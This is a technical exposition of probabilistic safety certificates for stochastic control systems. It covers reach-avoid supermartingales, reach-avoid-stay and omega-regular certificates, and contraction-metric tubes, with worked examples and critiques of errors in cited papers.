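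The fourth condition does not require V to fall in expectation inside the target or where V exceeds 1/(1−p). Inside the target, the run has already succeeded, so V only has to be nonnegative. Above 1/(1−p), the run already counts as a failure in the proof. The bound is pessimistic partly because a run that crosses this level and then recovers still counts as a failure.

### Why the conditions are enough

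Let λ = 1/(1−p), and fix an initial state x₀. Let T be the first time the system is in the target or at a state with V ≥ λ. Before T, define X(t) as V(x(t)). From T onwards, let X be 0 if the system is in the target at T, and λ otherwise. X(T) is at most V(x(T)), because V is at least 0 in the target and at least λ at a crossing. The expected value of X therefore falls by at least ε at every step before T. Since X is constant afterwards, it is a nonnegative supermartingale.

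Žikelić and colleagues next apply a theorem of the American mathematician Joseph Doob, by which every nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability 1. This rules out endless oscillation in X, but X could still settle at a value such as 0.6, with the system neither in the target nor above the level. The constant ε excludes that. Taking expectations at each step gives

E[X(t+1)] ≤ E[X(t)] − ε · P(T > t).

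Adding these inequalities over all t, and using the fact that X never drops below zero, gives

ε · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + …) ≤ V(x₀).

The sum in brackets is the expected value of T, so E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε. Since E[T] is finite, T is finite with probability 1, so almost every run ends in the target or at the level λ.

The probability that X ever reaches λ is at most V(x₀)/λ by the maximal inequality, and V(x₀)/λ is at most 1 − p. All other runs reach the target, and none of them enters the unsafe set first, because V is at least λ throughout that set. The system therefore reaches the target first with probability at least p.

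The proof shows that the probability of success from a particular x₀ is at least 1 − (1−p)V(x₀), which is stronger than the theorem's bound of p wherever V(x₀) < 1. The appendix of Žikelić and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the bound on E[T] as V(x₀) instead of V(x₀)/ε. This does not affect the theorem, which only needs E[T] to be finite. Xia and Cosner (2026) prove a time bound of the same form, V(x₀)/ε, for continuous time in *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems*.

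The method cannot give p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, because 1/(1−p) would be infinite. If there is no unsafe set, the third condition no longer applies, and a nonnegative V that falls by ε everywhere outside the target proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1.

### Why the fall must be strict

The proof that the system reaches its target requires ε > 0. With ε = 0, V only has to be non-increasing in expectation. For example, the system x(t+1) = x(t) never moves. The sets are those of the running example: initial |x| ≤ 0.5, unsafe |x| ≥ 1 and target |x| ≤ 0.3. The function V = 4x² is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 4 on the unsafe set, and its expected next value equals its present value. It meets all the conditions for p = 0.75 except the strict fall. The system never becomes unsafe, but from x = 0.5 it never reaches the target either. The maximal inequality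 still bounds the probability of becoming unsafe when ε = 0, but the bound on T divides by ε, so it can no longer show that the system reaches the target.

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) makes this omission for certificates that do not change with time. It uses a function R, intended as a lower bound on the probability of success, and relates it to the RASM by R = 1 − (1−p)V. The paper requires only that the expected next value of R be no lower than its present value, which amounts to ε = 0. For the motionless system, R = max(0, 1 − x²) meets these conditions, so the paper's corollary implies that the system reaches the target from x = 0.5 with probability at least 0.75. The proof by induction fails at its first step, because with no steps left the probability of success is zero everywhere outside the target,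 while R is 0.75 at the starting point. The corollary therefore fails for finite horizons as well as for the infinite one. The paper's time-varying certificates include the missing condition and are sound.

### Three certificates for the running example

For V = 4x² in the running example, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), the largest initial value of V is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the smallest unsafe value is 4, so p = 0.75 if V falls as required. The expected next value of V is four times the one computed earlier for x², or 2.56x² + 0.04, so the expected fall is 1.44x² − 0.04. This is negative near x = 0, but those states are inside the target, where V is allowed to rise. Outside the target, the expected fall is smallest at the edge, |x| = 0.3, where it is 0.1296 − 0.04 = 0.0896, which serves as ε.

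For V = 16x⁴ the level is 16 and p = 0.9375. The expected fall is

16(0.5904x⁴ − 0.0384x² − 0.0003),

or about 0.0164 at |x| = 0.3, and it grows from there outwards.

For V = cosh(10x)/cosh(5), V at |x| = 1 is cosh(10)/cosh(5) ≈ 148.4, which gives p ≈ 0.9933. The expected next value is e^(1/2) cosh(8x)/cosh(5). At |x| = 0.3, V is 10.07/74.21 and its expected next value is 9.16/74.21, so the expected decrease is about 0.0122. This decrease also grows with |x|.

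| V(x) | Level 1/(1−p) | ε, the fall at x = 0.3 | p | Bound on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x² | 4 | 0.0896 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 16x⁴ | 16 | 0.0164 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| cosh(10x)/cosh(5) | 148.4 | 0.0122 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |

We can estimate the true probability by following the distribution of x from x(0) = 0.5 and removing, at each step, the runs that have reached the target or the unsafe set. About 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ of runs end in the unsafe set. The best bound in the table is about 19,000 times higher.

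A steeper function would help, but the edge of the target limits how steep it can be. At |x| = 0.3, the pull towards the centre is weak, and the noise raises the average of a steep function more than the pull lowers it. For example, cosh(12x) is 18.31 at the edge and its expected next value is 18.36, so it narrowly fails the fourth condition.

### Using the values inside the target

A designer can get round this limit, because V may take any nonnegative values inside the target. Let r(x) be 1 for |x| ≥ 0.3 and 0 for |x| ≤ 0.29, with a straight line in between, and let

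V(x) = (cosh(20x) + 4000 r(x)) / (cosh(10) + 4000).

The term cosh(20x) rises on average wherever |x| is below about 0.5, by at most 902. But from every state with |x| between 0.3 and 0.5, the system has at least a 14% chance of landing in the target at the next step, which removes the 4,000 term from V. The margin is smallest near |x| = 0.466, where cosh(20x) rises by about 813 on average and the 4,000 term falls by about 873 on average. Dividing the difference by cosh(10) + 4000 ≈ 15,013 gives ε ≈ 0.004. The level is now about 16,200, and the bound on the failure probability drops from 0.0067 to 0.00006.

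As with barrier certificates, the exact failure probability can be used to build a certificate whose bound is as close to the true value as the designer likes. Let q(x) be the probability of failure from x, and τ(x) the expected number of steps until the run reaches either set. Outside the target, q stays the same on average from one step to the next, while τ falls by exactly 1, so λq + ετ falls by exactly ε. As ε shrinks, the bound from this function approaches the true failure probability. This function may jump at the edge of a set, so a RASM needs a slightly smoothed version. The formula separates the looseness due to the theorem from the looseness due to the choice of function.

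Xia and Cosner use its continuous-time counterpart in this way. They test it on a probe drifting through a field of debris, where they can compute the exact probability of success on a grid. The region where their certificate guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8 covers 93.6% of the region where the true probability is at least 0.8. The ideal certificate with the same rate of fall covers 99.2%, so most of the shortfall comes from the family of functions they searched.

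### What the theorem assumes

Žikelić and colleagues assume that the designer knows the probability distribution of the disturbance and that each step's disturbance is drawn independently from it. The fourth condition is an inequality about an expected value, which is undefined without that distribution.

They also assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous and that the system never leaves a compact (closed and bounded) state space. The proof above uses neither Lipschitz continuity nor compactness, but the computer check relies on both to test the fourth condition at finitely many grid points and extend the result to the states in between. The proof does need V to satisfy its conditions wherever the system can go. In the running example, the Gaussian noise can carry x to any real number, so the state space can't be bounded, but the three functions in the table satisfy their conditions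 on the whole real line.

If a program has checked a neural network only on a box, and noise can push the system out of that box, the proof must also account for the runs that leave. One way is to count every state outside the box as unsafe and give it a value of at least λ when computing the expected value. Another is to bound the probability of leaving the box separately and subtract it from p, as Xia and Cosner do for a simulated ball that a robot kicks through an obstacle course.

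### Arrival by a deadline

The theorem guarantees arrival at some finite time, but a user may need it within 20 steps. The bound E[T] ≤ V(x₀)/ε limits the average arrival time, though loosely. Starting from |x| = 0.5, it gives 11 steps for 4x², 61 for 16x⁴ and 82 for the hyperbolic cosine, while the true average is about three. The time bound is tightest for 4x², which has the worst probability bound, because the steeper functions are nearly flat at the edge of the target and fall slowly there. Xia and Cosner report a similar gap for a simulated hopping robot, which needs 32.6 time units on average to lose its excess energy, while the certificate's bound is 200.

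The proportional fall of V gives a better result. Outside the target, the expected next value of x² is at most 0.64 + 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.751 times its present value. The average of x² over the runs that are still going at step n is therefore at most 0.25 × 0.751ⁿ, if finished runs count as zero. Every unfinished run has x² ≥ 0.09, so

P(T > n) ≤ (0.25/0.09) × 0.751ⁿ,

which is about 0.009 for n = 20. For every certificate above, V reaches its level exactly at |x| = 1, so T is the same time in each case and the bounds can be added. The chance of failing is at most 0.00006 and the chance of still being under way after 20 steps is at most 0.009. The system therefore reaches the target first, and within the horizon, with probability at least 0.99.

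Mazouz and colleagues handle deadlines directly, with a separate function for each number k of steps left, as in their work on moving obstacles. The exact probability S_k(x) of success within k steps obeys the same recursion as the exact failure probability, except that it is 1 on the target and 0 on the unsafe set. A certificate R(x, k) has to lie below S_k. Leaving out some constants that make the search easier, it is enough that

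- R(x, k) ≤ 1 on the target and R(x, k) ≤ 0 on the unsafe set,
- R(x, 0) ≤ 0 at every state outside the target,
- R(x, k) ≤ E[R(x(t+1), k−1) | x(t) = x] + β_k at every other state, for k ≥ 1.

The probability of success within H steps is then at least the smallest initial value of R(x, H), minus the sum β₁ + … + β_H. The second condition, which the time-independent version lacks, replaces ε here because a run that is still outside the target when time runs out contributes nothing to the bound. However, searching for one polynomial per step increases the worst-case computation by a factor of (H+1)³, which is about 9,000 for 20 steps.

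### After arrival

A RASM gives no information about the system after it first reaches the target. In the running example, a system at x = 0.3 has a 27% chance of leaving the target at the next step. In the long run it spends about 7% of its steps outside the target, and it eventually enters the unsafe set with probability 1. This does not contradict p = 0.9933, which covers only the time up to the first arrival.

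Proving that the system reaches the target first is enough if a spacecraft is docking or another controller takes over at the target. But a car that has returned to the centre of its lane must also stay in the lane, and proving that requires a second certificate or a stronger one.

### Continuous time

The running example describes the state at whole time steps only, and a physical system could touch the unsafe set between two of them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, therefore work with a stochastic differential equation,

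dX = f(X) dt + g(X) dW,

in which f is the drift, W is Brownian motion and g sets the strength of the noise. The expected change over one step becomes an expected rate of change, which the infinitesimal generator G computes:

GV(x) = lim (E[V(X(h)) | X(0) = x] − V(x)) / h as h → 0.

With one state variable and a V that does not depend on time, this works out as

GV = f V′ + ½ g² V″.

The first term is the rate of change along the drift. The second is there because noise raises the average of a function that curves upwards and lowers the average of one that curves downwards. With several state variables, the second term becomes ½ tr(g gᵀ ∇²V), as Xia and Cosner write it, where ∇²V is the matrix of second derivatives. Neustroev and colleagues print a version without the mixed derivatives, which is correct for their two test systems, where the noise in different variables is independent, but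 wrong in general.

The curvature term can change whether V rises or falls on average. One of the paper's examples is dX = 0.4X dt + X dW. The drift alone would make X grow exponentially, so a designer who checked only the drift would reject this system. Taking V = x² gives GV = 1.8x², so V rises on average. Taking V = |x|^0.1, which curves downwards, gives GV = −0.005|x|^0.1, so V falls on average, and X does shrink to zero with probability 1.

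The running example is the process dX = −0.223X dt + 0.111 dW observed once per unit of time. For V = 4x², the generator gives GV = −1.784x² + 0.049, which is about −0.11 at |x| = 0.3 and lower for larger |x|. The same function therefore proves p = 0.75 for the continuous path, including between observations.

The RASM conditions carry over with GV ≤ −ζ in place of the expected fall by ε. The rate ζ may shrink with time, as long as its integral over all time is infinite. Xia and Cosner extend the method to systems that also jump, such as a robot whose foot hits the ground. V must fall at a fixed rate between jumps and not rise on average across a jump. They also have to prove that infinitely many jumps cannot occur in a finite time, since otherwise the model might stop describing the system before it reaches the target.

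### Reaching the target and staying there

Neustroev and colleagues also add a guarantee for the time after arrival, in what they call a reach-avoid-stay certificate. It uses four levels, α_S < β_S < α_RA < β_RA. The upper two correspond to 1 and 1/(1−p). V must be at most α_RA on the initial set and at least β_RA on the unsafe set, and must fall on average in between. For the lower two, all states with V ≤ β_S must lie inside the target, where V must keep falling on average until it reaches α_S. According to their theorem, the system reaches the target safely with probability at least 1 − α_RA/β_RA and then stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α_S/β_S.

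The second bound doesn't follow from the conditions as printed. The proof applies the maximal inequality from the moment when V reaches α_S, and this requires that V never rise on average afterwards. The conditions do not restrict V where it is below α_S. Consider

dX = X(1 − |X|)/(1 + |X|) dt + 0.5X dW

with V = x², and let the target be |x| ≤ 20. V falls on average wherever |x| ≥ 2, so with α_S = 4 and β_S = 400 the theorem promises that X stays in the target with probability at least 0.99. But near zero the drift pushes X outwards. X therefore returns to moderate values again and again, and each return gives the noise another chance to carry it out. From any starting point other than zero, X leaves the target with probability 1.

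Requiring GV ≤ 0 below α_S as well closes the gap. The system dX = −X dt + 0.5X dW satisfies this condition with V = x², since GV = −1.75x² everywhere. The gap does not affect the bound on reaching the target safely.

The repaired rule still applies only to some systems, because Neustroev and colleagues assume that the noise vanishes at an equilibrium inside the target, as it does when disturbances are proportional to the state. With noise of constant strength, as in the running example, the system eventually leaves every bounded target, so no certificate can prove that it stays there for ever. The designer can then prove only that the system stays for a finite time, using a barrier certificate that starts at arrival, or that it meets a weaker requirement, such as returning to the target again and again.

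### Returning for ever, and other temporal requirements

Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, give certificates for requirements of this kind. Their method covers linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and the wider class of ω-regular requirements, which a finite automaton can monitor on an infinite run. The building block is a Streett pair (A, B) of sets of states. A run satisfies it if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. A nonnegative function V proves this with probability 1 if, for some positive constants ε and M, its expected next value is

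- at least ε below V in the part of A outside B,
- at most M above V in B,
- no higher than V everywhere else.

If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, then from then on V would, on average, fall by ε infinitely often and never rise, which is impossible because V is nonnegative.

For the running example, let A be the set of all states and B the target, |x| ≤ 0.3. The function 4x² falls by at least 0.0896 on average outside the target and rises by at most 0.04 inside it, so the system returns to the target infinitely often with probability 1. It also enters the unsafe set with probability 1, so the return requirement must be combined with a safety requirement over a stated period.

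More complicated requirements need memory. For "visit the charging station after every delivery", the certificate has to distinguish a robot that has just made a delivery from one that has already recharged. Abate and colleagues run an automaton alongside the system and add the automaton's state to the system's. The designer then finds one function V for each Streett pair of the automaton.

These certificates establish only requirements that hold with probability 1, which excludes most safety requirements under unbounded noise. Two papers from spring 2025 removed this restriction. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) extends probability-1 certificates to give lower and upper bounds on the probability, first for requirements that do not depend on any finite initial part of the run, then for all ω-regular requirements. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular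 Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) reduces every ω-regular requirement to visiting a set of states infinitely often with probability at least p, again on the system combined with an automaton. Its example is a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, drifts downwards, and must visit the negative numbers infinitely often. The walk stops permanently if it ever passes 100, which has a small but positive probability, so no probability-1 certificate exists and one can prove only a bound p < 1.

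## Bounding the distance from a planned path with a contraction metric

A contraction metric compares trajectories with one another, whereas barrier certificates and reach-avoid supermartingales compare the state with fixed sets. The metric is a state-dependent measure of distance under which any two trajectories of the closed loop approach each other at a guaranteed rate. If one trajectory is the planned path and the other is the disturbed system's actual path, this rate limits how far apart they can drift, and the limit defines a tube around the planned path.

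### From neighbouring trajectories to distant ones

Take a closed loop without disturbance, ẋ = f(x, t), and two trajectories that start very close together. Their difference δ changes at the rate

δ̇ = Jδ,

where J = ∂f/∂x is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at the current state. Let M(x, t) be a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, and let δᵀMδ be the squared length of δ. Then M is a contraction metric with rate λ > 0 if at every state and time

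Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM ⪯ −2λM.

Here Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along a trajectory, and ⪯ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine published this condition in 1998. The proof that it makes trajectories converge takes one line:

d/dt (δᵀMδ) = δᵀ(Ṁ + MJ + JᵀM)δ ≤ −2λ δᵀMδ.

The squared length therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and the length at least as fast as e^(−λt).

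For trajectories that start far apart, draw a curve between the two starting points and let every point on it move with the system. The curve consists of short pieces that each shrink at rate λ, so its whole length does too. Suppose that the eigenvalues of M lie between m̲ and m̄ everywhere. A curve's ordinary length is then at most its length in the metric divided by √m̲, and its length in the metric is at most √m̄ times its ordinary length. If the curve starts out as a straight line, this gives

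|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ √(m̄/m̲) e^(−λt) |x₁(0) − x₂(0)|.

The tutorial *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) also proves a converse, that a suitable metric exists if neighbouring trajectories always converge exponentially.

Contraction is a stronger property than convergence to a resting point. One of the tutorial's examples is ẋ₁ = −x₁ + x₁x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁² − x₂. Every trajectory approaches the origin exponentially, because the squared distance from it falls at the rate 2(x₁² + x₂²). But at (0, 3) the first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is −1 + 3 = 2, so two trajectories that start near there and differ slightly in x₁ initially move apart. Ordinary distance is therefore not a contraction metric for this system.

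### The tube under a bounded disturbance

Now add a disturbance d of size at most D, so that ẋ = f(x, t) + d. Let ℓ be the length in the metric of the shortest curve between the planned state x* and the actual state x. Over a short time h, the undisturbed dynamics multiply this length by at most about 1 − λh. The disturbance moves the actual state by at most Dh, which adds at most √m̄ Dh to the length. Therefore

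ℓ̇ ≤ −λℓ + √m̄ D.

If the system starts on the planned path, solving this inequality and converting back to ordinary distance gives

|x(t) − x*(t)| ≤ (D/λ) √(m̄/m̲) (1 − e^(−λt)).

The radius of the tube approaches (D/λ)√(m̄/m̲) and never exceeds it. Tsukamoto and colleagues state the same bound, but their proof omits the change in M that the disturbance causes when M depends on the state. The shortest-curve argument avoids this gap.

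The factor √(m̄/m̲) can make the tube very wide. Consider the system

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 10x₂ + d₁, ẋ₂ = −x₂ + d₂.

It does not contract in ordinary distance, because a small difference in x₂ quickly produces a larger one in x₁. The metric M = diag(1, k²), which counts a difference in x₂ as k times as long, has the rate λ = 1 − 5/k for any k > 5:

| k | Rate λ | √(m̄/m̲) | Limiting radius |
|---|---|---|---|
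| 6 | 0.17 | 6 | 36D |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 20D |
| 20 | 0.75 | 20 | 27D |
| 100 | 0.95 | 100 | 105D |

The best choice is k = 10. Choosing k only for the fastest rate would lead to a large k and a poor tube. A constant disturbance can push this system 10.1D away from its path, so a radius of 20D is at most twice what is necessary. The designer can also keep the tube in the shape the metric gives it. For k = 10, this is an ellipse that extends 20D in the x₁ direction but only 2D in the x₂ direction, which helps if the obstacle lies in the x₂ direction.

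In discrete time, Tsukamoto and colleagues' condition becomes

JᵀM(t+1)J ⪯ ρ²M(t), with 0 < ρ < 1,

so that lengths shrink by at least the factor ρ at each step. The limiting radius is D√(m̄/m̲)/(1 − ρ).

In the running example, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + w(t), the Jacobian is 0.8, so with M = 1 the condition holds for ρ = 0.8. If |w| ≤ 0.1, the limiting radius is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. The planned path from x(0) = 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ, and the radius at step t is 0.5(1 − 0.8ᵗ). Their sum is 0.5 at every step, so the system never leaves |x| ≤ 0.5. The same bound follows from the barrier certificate |x| − 0.5. The tube is too wide to show that the system stays in the target |x| ≤ 0.3.

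### Conditions on the path and the region

Contraction alone does not establish safety, because a system can contract towards a dangerous path. If a faulty sensor in the running example adds 0.3 to the state at every step, the system becomes x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + 0.3 + w(t). The Jacobian is still 0.8 and the tube has the same radius, but all trajectories now gather around x = 1.5, inside the unsafe set. Tsukamoto and colleagues' example ẋ = −x + eᵗ contracts at rate 1, yet every trajectory goes to infinity. A safety proof must therefore also show that the planned path stays more than one tube radius away from the unsafe set.

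The planned path must also be feasible, meaning that the undisturbed system could follow it exactly. If the path has sharp corners that the vehicle cannot drive, the difference between ẋ* and f(x*, t) acts as an extra disturbance, and the designer must add its largest size to D. Tsukamoto and colleagues treat the error of a neural network that imitates a certified controller in the same way.

Many systems contract only in part of the state space. The inequality then has to hold throughout a region that contains the tube and the shortest curves inside it. A rate calculated only on the planned path can give a false bound. For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ + d, with the planned path x* = 0, contracts at rate 1 at the origin, which would give a radius of D. With a constant d = 0.4, however, ẋ is positive for every x ≥ 0 and the state grows without limit. On the interval |x| ≤ 1/3, the rate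 is at least 2/3, so the radius is 1.5D, and the tube fits inside the interval if D ≤ 0.22. The state then cannot leave the interval, because it would still be inside the tube up to the moment it left. The system can withstand disturbances up to about 0.385, so the proof covers somewhat more than half of that range.

### Control contraction metrics

So far the policy has been part of f. Manchester and Slotine (2015), in *Control Contraction Metrics*, leave it open and look for a metric from which a designer can construct a tracking controller. This extends contraction metrics in the way that control barrier functions extend barrier certificates. The system has the form ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, and A is the Jacobian of the right side with u held fixed. M is a control contraction metric if, for every δ ≠ 0 and every x and u,

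δᵀMB = 0 implies δᵀ(Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM)δ < 0.

Differences δ that satisfy δᵀMB = 0 are perpendicular, in the metric, to every direction in which the actuators can push. They must shrink without control, while the controller can shrink all the others.

The search for M happens offline. Under somewhat stronger conditions, it is enough to find M and a function ρ(x) such that

Ṁ + AᵀM + MA − ρMBBᵀM + 2λM ≺ 0,

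where ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues are negative. The unknown M appears here in a product with itself, which makes the search hard. Multiplying by W = M⁻¹ on both sides gives

−Ẇ + WAᵀ + AW − ρBBᵀ + 2λW ≺ 0,

which is linear in W and ρ. The search is therefore convex, so a solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Whether the solution is a matrix of polynomials or a neural network, somebody still has to prove the inequality over the whole region.

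The matrix K = −½ρBᵀM then gives the right correction for a very small error. For larger errors, the controller adds up small corrections while the system runs. At each moment it

1. measures the state x and looks up the planned state x* and planned action u*,
2. computes the shortest curve γ(s) in the metric, from γ(0) = x* to γ(1) = x,
3. applies u = u* + ∫₀¹ K(γ(s)) γ′(s) ds.

The second step is an optimisation problem, but Manchester and Slotine point out that it is generally simpler than the one in model predictive control, which at every step plans a whole trajectory subject to the dynamics. If M is constant, the shortest curve is a straight line. If K is also constant, the rule becomes u = u* + K(x − x*). For the open system in the running example, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), this gives u = u* − 0.2(x − x*). This rule multiplies the error by 0.8 at each step around any feasible path,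 including one that leads to a different lane.

Being able to track every feasible path is a strong requirement. In one of Manchester and Slotine's examples,

ẋ₁ = −2x₁ + x₁² − x₂² + u, ẋ₂ = −6x₂ + 2x₁x₂,

the feedback u = −x₁² − x₂² brings every state to the origin. But the system also has a resting point at (3, √3), and no control can take it there from a state with x₂ = 0, because x₂ then stays at zero. A designer who only needs to reach the origin should use a Lyapunov function here. The theory also assumes that u can take any value, so the designer has to check separately that the actuators can supply the corrections needed inside the tube.

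Manchester and Slotine's main theorem needs a further condition. Manchester and Chaffey (2017), in *An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"*, give the counterexample ẋ = −x + x²u with M = 1. This system meets the original condition, which restricts it only at x = 0, where the input has no effect and the system contracts. The constant path x* = 1 with u* = 1 is feasible, but a system that starts at x = 0 can never reach it. The theorem holds if the columns of B are linearly independent at every state, or under the stronger conditions that lead to K above. All the examples in the original paper meet those stronger conditions.

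### Random noise and the mean-square bound

Gaussian noise has no largest size D, so the deviation has no certain limit. Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2007), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, bound its average square instead. Let the system contract at rate λ in ordinary distance, and let C be an upper limit on the total strength of the noise, meaning the rate at which it adds variance over all state variables together. If X is the noisy trajectory and V = |X − x*|², then the expected rate of change of V is at most −2λV + C. For a system that starts on the planned path, this gives

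E|X(t) − x*(t)|² ≤ C/(2λ).

The mean-square distance between two independent noisy runs can be twice as large, C/λ. Linear systems with one state variable approach both limits, so no smaller constant is correct in general. Pham (2008) proves the discrete-time version in *Analysis of Discrete and Hybrid Stochastic Systems by Nonlinear Contraction Theory*. For two independent runs of our example, the discrete-time limit is 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.056, which is again the exact long-run value.

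If M depends on the state, noise also changes the lengths through the curvature of M. To account for this, Tsukamoto and colleagues require the system to contract faster. The extra contraction rate grows with the noise and with how quickly the derivatives of M vary.

To get from an average to a probability, Pham and colleagues apply Markov's inequality to the distance, which produces a radius proportional to 1/δ for a failure probability of δ. (From here on, δ is this probability and no longer a difference between trajectories.) Applying the inequality to the squared distance, as Tsukamoto and colleagues do, gives the better radius

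√(C/(2λ)) × √(1/δ).

For δ = 10⁻⁶ the second factor is 1,000. The bound also applies to only one moment at a time. The maximal inequality does not extend it to the whole run because V is not a supermartingale. V is zero on the planned path, so noise can only increase it there.

### Probabilistic tubes

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, replace √(1/δ) by √log(1/δ), which is 3.7 for δ = 10⁻⁶. They assume that the system has n state variables and contracts at rate λ in ordinary distance everywhere, and that the strength of the noise is at most σ in every direction. At any single time t, with probability at least 1 − δ,

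|X(t) − x*(t)| ≤ σ √((1 − e^(−2λt))/(2λ)) √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)),

where ε₁ = log(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², for any ε between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Their main theorem covers the whole run up to time T. With probability at least 1 − δ, every t ≤ T satisfies

|X(t) − x*(t)| ≤ σ e^(−λt) √((e^(2λT) − 1)/(2λ)) √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)).

The proof uses the maximal inequality with an exponential function in place of the square. Let v = X − x*, and let Φ(v) be the average of e^(η⟨u,v⟩) over all unit vectors u, where ⟨u,v⟩ is the scalar product and η > 0 is a constant. In one dimension the only unit vectors are 1 and −1, so Φ(v) = cosh(ηv), the type of function that gave the best barrier certificate for the running example.

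Suppose first that λ = 0, so that the undisturbed dynamics never increase |v|. Φ depends only on |v| and grows with it, so the dynamics cannot raise Φ. The noise raises its average at a rate of at most ½η²σ²Φ. Hence

exp(½η²σ²(T − t)) Φ(v(t))

is a nonnegative supermartingale, which starts at exp(½η²σ²T) because Φ(0) = 1. At distance r, Φ is at least (1 − ε²)^(n/2) e^(εηr). The maximal inequality therefore gives

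P(|v(t)| ≥ r for some t ≤ T) ≤ (1 − ε²)^(−n/2) exp(½η²σ²T − εηr).

The best choice is η = εr/(σ²T), which turns the last factor into exp(−ε²r²/(2σ²T)). Setting the bound equal to δ and solving for r gives the theorem for λ = 0. If λ > 0, the same argument applies to e^(λt)v(t), because the factor e^(λt) cancels the contraction. The accumulated noise is then σ²(e^(2λT) − 1)/(2λ) instead of σ²T.

In the continuous-time version of the running example, dX = −0.223X dt + 0.111 dW, the deviation has a long-run standard deviation of 0.167. For δ = 10⁻⁶ at a single late time, the radii are:

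| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| Mean-square bound | 167 |
| Liu and colleagues, with the best ε | 0.94 |
| Exact Gaussian value | 0.82 |

The best ε here is about 0.98. Liu and colleagues report ε = 1/16 for their experiments, which would make the tubes about 15 times as wide as ε = 15/16 would. The value 1/16 is probably a misprint.

In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model predictive controller has to move three masses, connected by springs and dampers, while keeping their positions and speed within limits. It plans inside a safe set shrunk by the radius of the tube. With a tube based on Markov's inequality, the planner found no solution for any δ below 0.04, but with the new tube it found one for δ = 0.002, and none of 3,000 simulated runs broke a limit.

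For a contracting system over a long horizon, however, the factor e^(λ(T−t)) makes the tube from the whole-run theorem far too wide at early times. In the continuous-time example with T = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the radius is 0.94 at the end but about 82 at the start, where the true deviation is zero. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the horizon into short intervals, apply the single-time bound at the end of each interval and the whole-run theorem within it, and add up the failure probabilities. With intervals of length 0.01, the radius in the example is at most 1.25 throughout.

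### Metrics and rates that change with time

A controller that follows a demanding manoeuvre rarely contracts at the same rate throughout. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions*, extend the theorems to a metric M(t) and a rate λ(t) that change with time but not with the state. Let Λ(t) be the integral of the rate from 0 to t, and m̄(t) the largest eigenvalue of M(t). The deviation, measured in M(t), is then at most

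e^(−Λ(t)) √(Ψ(t)) √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(1/δ)), where Ψ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ m̄(s) σ² e^(2Λ(s)) ds,

with probability at least 1 − δ at a single time. Replacing Ψ(t) by Ψ(T) gives the bound for the whole run. The rate may even be negative for a while, which means that trajectories move apart, as long as the designer accepts the wider tube that results.

The third theorem again divides the horizon into short intervals. In the printed formula, the term for each interval uses Λ measured from time zero, so the term grows exponentially with t. An implementation should restart Λ at the beginning of each interval, as the proof does.

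The case study is a simulated aircraft that takes off vertically and has to reach a goal within 2.5 seconds while avoiding three obstacles. For δ = 10⁻⁴, the radius of the tube, projected onto the aircraft's position, was at most 0.54, whereas the mean-square method gave more than 10. The paper describes its result as a formal guarantee of 99.99%, but the guarantee depends on a contraction rate that was estimated by sampling and has not been proved. All 10,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles, but this shows only that the failure probability is below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence, which is too weak to confirm the 99.99% figure.

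### The running example with Gaussian noise

In discrete time, a designer can bound the deviation at each step and add up the failure probabilities, which is called a union bound. In the running example the deviation at step t is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance as the state, s² = 0.01(1 − 0.64ᵗ)/0.36. The planned path from any initial state satisfies |x*(t)| ≤ 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ, so the system is safe at step t if the deviation is smaller than r = 1 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ. With Φ = cosh, the argument for a single time gives

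P(|x(t) − x*(t)| ≥ r) ≤ 2 exp(−r²/(2s²)).

At the third step, again the most dangerous, r = 0.744 and s = 0.143, and the bound is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. The bounds for all twenty steps add up to 0.000011. Other ways of bounding the same deviations give different totals:

| Bound at each step | Failure within 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Mean square, s²/r² | 0.62 |
| Liu and colleagues' formula for n variables, same δ at every step | 0.00023 |
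| 2 exp(−r²/(2s²)) | 0.000011 |
| Exact Gaussian probability | 0.0000008 |

The general formula is weaker than the third line partly because it has to work in any dimension and partly because it allows every step the same failure probability, although the third step needs far more than the first. Even the last line is about twice the sum of 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ found earlier for the unsafe set itself, because the tube is symmetric and also counts deviations towards the centre of the lane as failures.

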